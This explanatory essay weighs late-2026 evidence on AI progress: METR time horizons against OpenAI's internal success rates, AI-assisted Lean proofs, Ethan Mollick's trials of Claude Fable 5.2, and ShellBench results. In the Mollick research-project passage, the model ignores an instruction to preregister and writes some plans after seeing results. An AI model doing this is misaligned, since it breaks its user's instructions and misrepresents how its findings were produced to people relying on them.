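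He compares these figures with what METR's benchmark would probably show for the same models, which he estimates from their ECI scores. Among models that METR has tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with every five additional ECI points. The projections are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times its figure, and roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times its figure. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

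Naam's adjustment to the OpenAI figure allows for tasks that failed because the researcher's request was ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke, rather than through any fault of the model. Such failures can greatly reduce a measured 80 percent horizon. Suppose an agent's true 50 percent horizon is two hours and its true 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes, on the curve METR uses with β = 1. If one request in ten is impossible, the agent must succeed on 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. It manages that only on tasks of up to 15 minutes, so its measured horizon is half the true one. If one request in five is impossible, the agent must succeed on all the others, which the curve doesn't allow at any task length. Naam tried a range of assumptions and found that his conclusions barely changed, but an 80 percent horizon measured in an ordinary workplace will always be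 sensitive to these failures.

The best argument that the gap is overstated is that the two figures are based on different people's working times. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's contractors more than two hours. Naam accepts this point, and notes that METR and *AI 2027* had already made it, but says it can't explain a 33-fold gap.

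The correction explains a good part of the gap, though. Dividing by ten leaves factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. If horizons double every four months, that would reduce the internal results' lag behind the benchmark from 20 or 21 months to seven or eight. Ten is the top of the range, so the true lag is probably between these estimates. The ECI conversion adds more uncertainty, since an error of five points in a model's score would change the factor by two.

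Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This claim matters more for the question of pace, since a constant gap would only delay everything by a fixed time. The table gives a rough check, made by fitting METR's curve to the two published success rates for each month. The fit assumes task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

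| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2× |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7× |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6× |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 80 percent row deserves little weight on its own because it extrapolates a long way, from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. But it is consistent with Naam's claim that reliability on short tasks hardly improved. The 50 percent horizon grew much faster. It doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's new tasks. Agents became far more likely to finish long jobs but failed at short ones about as often as before. Unclear requests and broken tools would produce this pattern, because a better model can't fix them.

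Success rates at work can also hide improvement, because people change what they ask for. OpenAI gives this warning about its own data. Suppose agents complete 50 percent of routine three-hour tasks and 10 percent of difficult ones, and a fifth of the tasks are difficult. The overall success rate is 42 percent. A better model then completes 70 percent of the routine tasks and 30 percent of the difficult ones, so researchers give it more difficult tasks, which now make up three-fifths of the total. The overall rate rises only 4 points, to 46 percent, even though the success rate on each kind of task rose 20 points.

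The bias can also run in the other direction. Researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop assigning them those tasks, which raises the success rate without any change in the model. Nobody can tell which effect was larger at OpenAI without a benchmark in which each new model attempts the same tasks.

Naam is right that even a time horizon of nine hours or a week doesn't mean an AI company can give a model a day's research and expect it to finish. His evidence for slow improvement is weaker, because it comes mainly from the success rate most affected by things other than the model.

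### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence that AI has advanced outside benchmarks comes from mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 about the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function equals zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis states that at all its other zeros the real part of the input is exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average spacing, so mathematicians have proved many theorems about primes by assuming that the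 hypothesis is true. Alpöge's release also covered a generalised version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, whose zeros give similar information about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Alpöge first released about 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. If every step passes, it doesn't matter how long the proof is or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

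Such a check can still mislead. The code may prove a statement that looks like the famous one but is subtly easier, the proof may rely on an extra assumption, or the kernel may have a bug. In this case, people checked for all three within days. The organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, jointly certified on 21 November that the statement and proof were correct and used only Lean's standard axioms. The statement matches a version of the hypothesis that Mathlib's contributors had already vetted. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others ran the proof through independent kernels.

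A much shorter version of about 76,000 lines has since also passed several independent checks. VentureBeat credits it to Luke Sernau and collaborators, while thezvi writes that Anthropic used Claude to produce it. Readable explanations have begun to appear, but peer review is far from complete, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still lists the problem as open.

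So there is very good reason to believe that the hypothesis is true and that the Lean code proves it. Mathematicians have not yet worked out which ideas in the argument are essential and what else those ideas can prove, as they would with a colleague's proof. Alpöge, a professional number theorist, collaborated with Claude for six weeks, so the model did not solve the problem alone.

An earlier result shows more clearly what a model can contribute. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude raised a proven lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic says this was an unintended by-product of a request about the hypothesis itself. Claude offered to write up the finding and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague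 Ralph Furman checked it, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Anthropic also sent the paper to two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston.

Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed, but that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof. Neither statement was about timing, and the November proof may rest on other techniques, so they weren't necessarily wrong. Still, nobody following the problem in August could have told from its public record that a proof was three months away. Solving a famous problem is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, so even a steadily improving system would solve one without warning.

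Other announcements of the same month have weaker support. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, are different. Leslie Valiant raised the question in 1979. It asks, roughly, whether some polynomials that are easy to define take impossibly many additions and multiplications to compute. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that whether its Lean statements match the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers". The logic may be flawless, but nobody can be sure that the code proves Valiant's conjecture until specialists check that the statements match.

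In physics, Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the world. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he developed with Astra. It remains unverified, and other physicists dispute it. Physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, and Astra did most of the detailed proof. He calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

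### Whether success carries over from work that can be checked

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a 46 percent success rate on an afternoon's research are less contradictory than they look. The proof is the best result from an unknown number of attempts at many problems, while the success rate is an average over everything researchers asked for. How useful a low average is depends on the price of checking:

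cost per good result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose each attempt by a model at a task costs $50 and one in ten succeeds. If a program can check the answers for almost nothing, a correct answer costs about $500 on average. If an expert has to spend $1,000 worth of time checking each answer, a correct one costs $10,500 on average, and the expert may prefer to do the work unaided. Cheaper checking can therefore make a model much more productive even if its capabilities stay the same.

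Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks where a program can check the answers, so we would expect models to be strongest on those tasks. METR's November results are consistent with this.

OpenAI's data fit less well with the idea that agents do best on work a program can check. Agents completed only 25 percent of the work on code for serving a model without help, even though a program can check whether that code runs. They completed 69 percent of communication tasks, which no program can really grade. Task length may explain some of this, since writing an update takes less time than rebuilding a server. The standard for communication tasks may also be looser, because a mediocre summary counts as finished and code that crashes doesn't. Still, the division between checkable and uncheckable work is too simple to predict which jobs agents will do well. The 29 percent completion rate for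 building training and testing environments is easier to reconcile with METR's finding, since both concern work that involves deciding what is worth measuring.

The proof is some evidence that judgement carries over. Lean can confirm that a lemma is correct, but not that it will be useful 10,000 lines later, so somebody had to choose which true statements to prove. Alpöge may have made many of those choices. If Claude made a large share, it has a kind of research judgement, at least in a field where it can test its guesses within minutes. An AI researcher whose experiment takes three weeks and a thousand chips has far fewer chances to find out that a hunch was wrong.

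When work is hard to check, people may not even agree on whether a model has succeeded. thezvi thinks models remain remarkably bad at writing, and quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper on how hard it is to get good prose out of them. The same post quotes Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the ten-ability definition of AGI, calling Google's new Gemini Neon great at writing. Nobody could turn that disagreement into a trend line, which is partly why records of AI progress rely so heavily on code and mathematics.

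### Jaggedness in use

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he says it is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he calls it a "Jagged AGI". He thinks its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

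Mollick first gave Fable a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and asked for a game console. As far as he knows, there are no public instructions for this. Fable worked out from the keyboard's existing software how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, and produced six playable games on the first try.

Mollick then told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments are planning. By the time it produced the first issues, it had read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped the project before it took anyone's money, because some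 of the infrastructure it needed didn't exist yet. He also doubted that it could handle sales and marketing without a few hours of human help a week.

Taste was a bigger problem in Mollick's next trial. He asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The model covered all 35 major works, and he found no serious factual errors. But its first version was dull, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. It also gave confident readings of the poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick noticed it.

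Mollick's last example is a whole research project. Fable chose a question, found the data and wrote a paper on the cost of registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17 percent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50, without a comparable change in later business activity. Mollick rates the work above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper is 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism from its reviewing agents with another analysis and never cut anything. He had asked it to preregister the study by publicly filing its plans before seeing results, but it didn't, and it wrote some of the plans after the earlier results were in. No human has checked the findings in full.

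One enthusiastic user chose the tasks in these trials, and no human team did the same work for comparison, but the results agree quite well with the more systematic evidence. Fable was excellent at producing things and poor at deciding when they were dull, too long or finished. METR's judges found models weak in roughly the same areas.

Everyday tasks can also expose this unevenness. ShellBench, a test that several organisations including Hugging Face and the University of California, Berkeley, built from records of how people use agents, gives models errands in a simulated life with emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, gives GPT-6 Astra the highest score. Yet over three identical runs, that model succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. Such consistency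 is hard to achieve, since an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time would manage three in a row only 42 percent of the time if its attempts were independent. But people expect it of anyone who pays their bills. In one bill-paying task, agents recommended duplicate or wrong payments in 40.3 percent of attempts. In another task, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5 percent of the time.

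The software around the model, called the harness, affected scores here too. Astra beat Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in another, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in the first and 38.1 percent in the second. The testers didn't use the companies' own consumer apps, so customers could get better or worse results.
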